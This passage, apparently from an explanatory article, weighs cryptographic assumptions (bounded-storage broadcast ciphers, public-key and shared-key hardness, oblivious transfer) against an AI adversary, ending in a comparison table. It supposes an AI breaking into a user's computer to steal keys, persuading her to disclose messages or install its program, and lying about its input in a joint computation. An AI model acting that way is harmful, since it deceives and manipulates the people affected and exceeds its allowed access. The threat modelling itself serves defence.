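Both assumptions concern an adversary who attacks the messages themselves. According to a warning in Infosecurity Magazine, attackers very rarely attack the cryptography, even when it is bad, and instead attack its implementation. Anthropic's model had found errors in several widely used encryption libraries before it found weaknesses in algorithms. A storage-bounded cipher would need new software and receivers, which would have had far less testing than ordinary ones.

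An AI that has broken into Alice's computer can read her messages there and steal her keys. A stolen broadcast key helps the AI only if it gets the key before the broadcast ends, but a stolen key for an ordinary cipher usually exposes all the recorded traffic encrypted with it.

The AI could also persuade Alice to tell it what she wrote, or convince her that a program it supplies is safe to install. Limiting its memory or computing power would not make her harder to persuade.

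In a joint computation, the protocol hides each party's input but doesn't check that it is true. In the merger example, an AI acting for Bob's company could falsely claim that the company is interested and so learn whether Alice's company is, even though the oblivious transfer worked as intended.

The following table lists the assumptions that Alice and Bob could make about an AI, apart from these shared weaknesses.

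| Assumption | How long it has to hold | What breaks it | Effect on earlier messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI can store at most m bits of a broadcast | Until the broadcast ends | More disks, copies, rented machines or allies than expected, or a broadcast that isn't random enough | None, if the limit held at the time |
| All the AI's memory, including working memory, stays below m bits | Throughout the protocol, or as long as the key is in use | Any extra memory during that time | Depends on the protocol; with the parity cipher, stored ciphertexts become readable if the key leaks |
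| A public-key problem is hard | As long as the messages must stay secret | A better algorithm or, for some problems, a large quantum computer | Recorded messages become readable |
| A shared-key cipher is hard to break | As long as the messages must stay secret | A much better attack on the cipher | Recorded messages become readable |
| A public key agreement is secure during the broadcast, and storage is limited | Until the broadcast ends | A fast attack on the key agreement, too much storage, or a way to use the encrypted conversation to choose what to store | None, if neither limit failed and no such method existed |
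| Either a cipher is secure or storage was limited, with independent keys | Storage limit until the broadcast ends; cipher for as long as the messages matter | Only the failure of both | Readable only if the AI stored enough of the broadcast and later broke the cipher |
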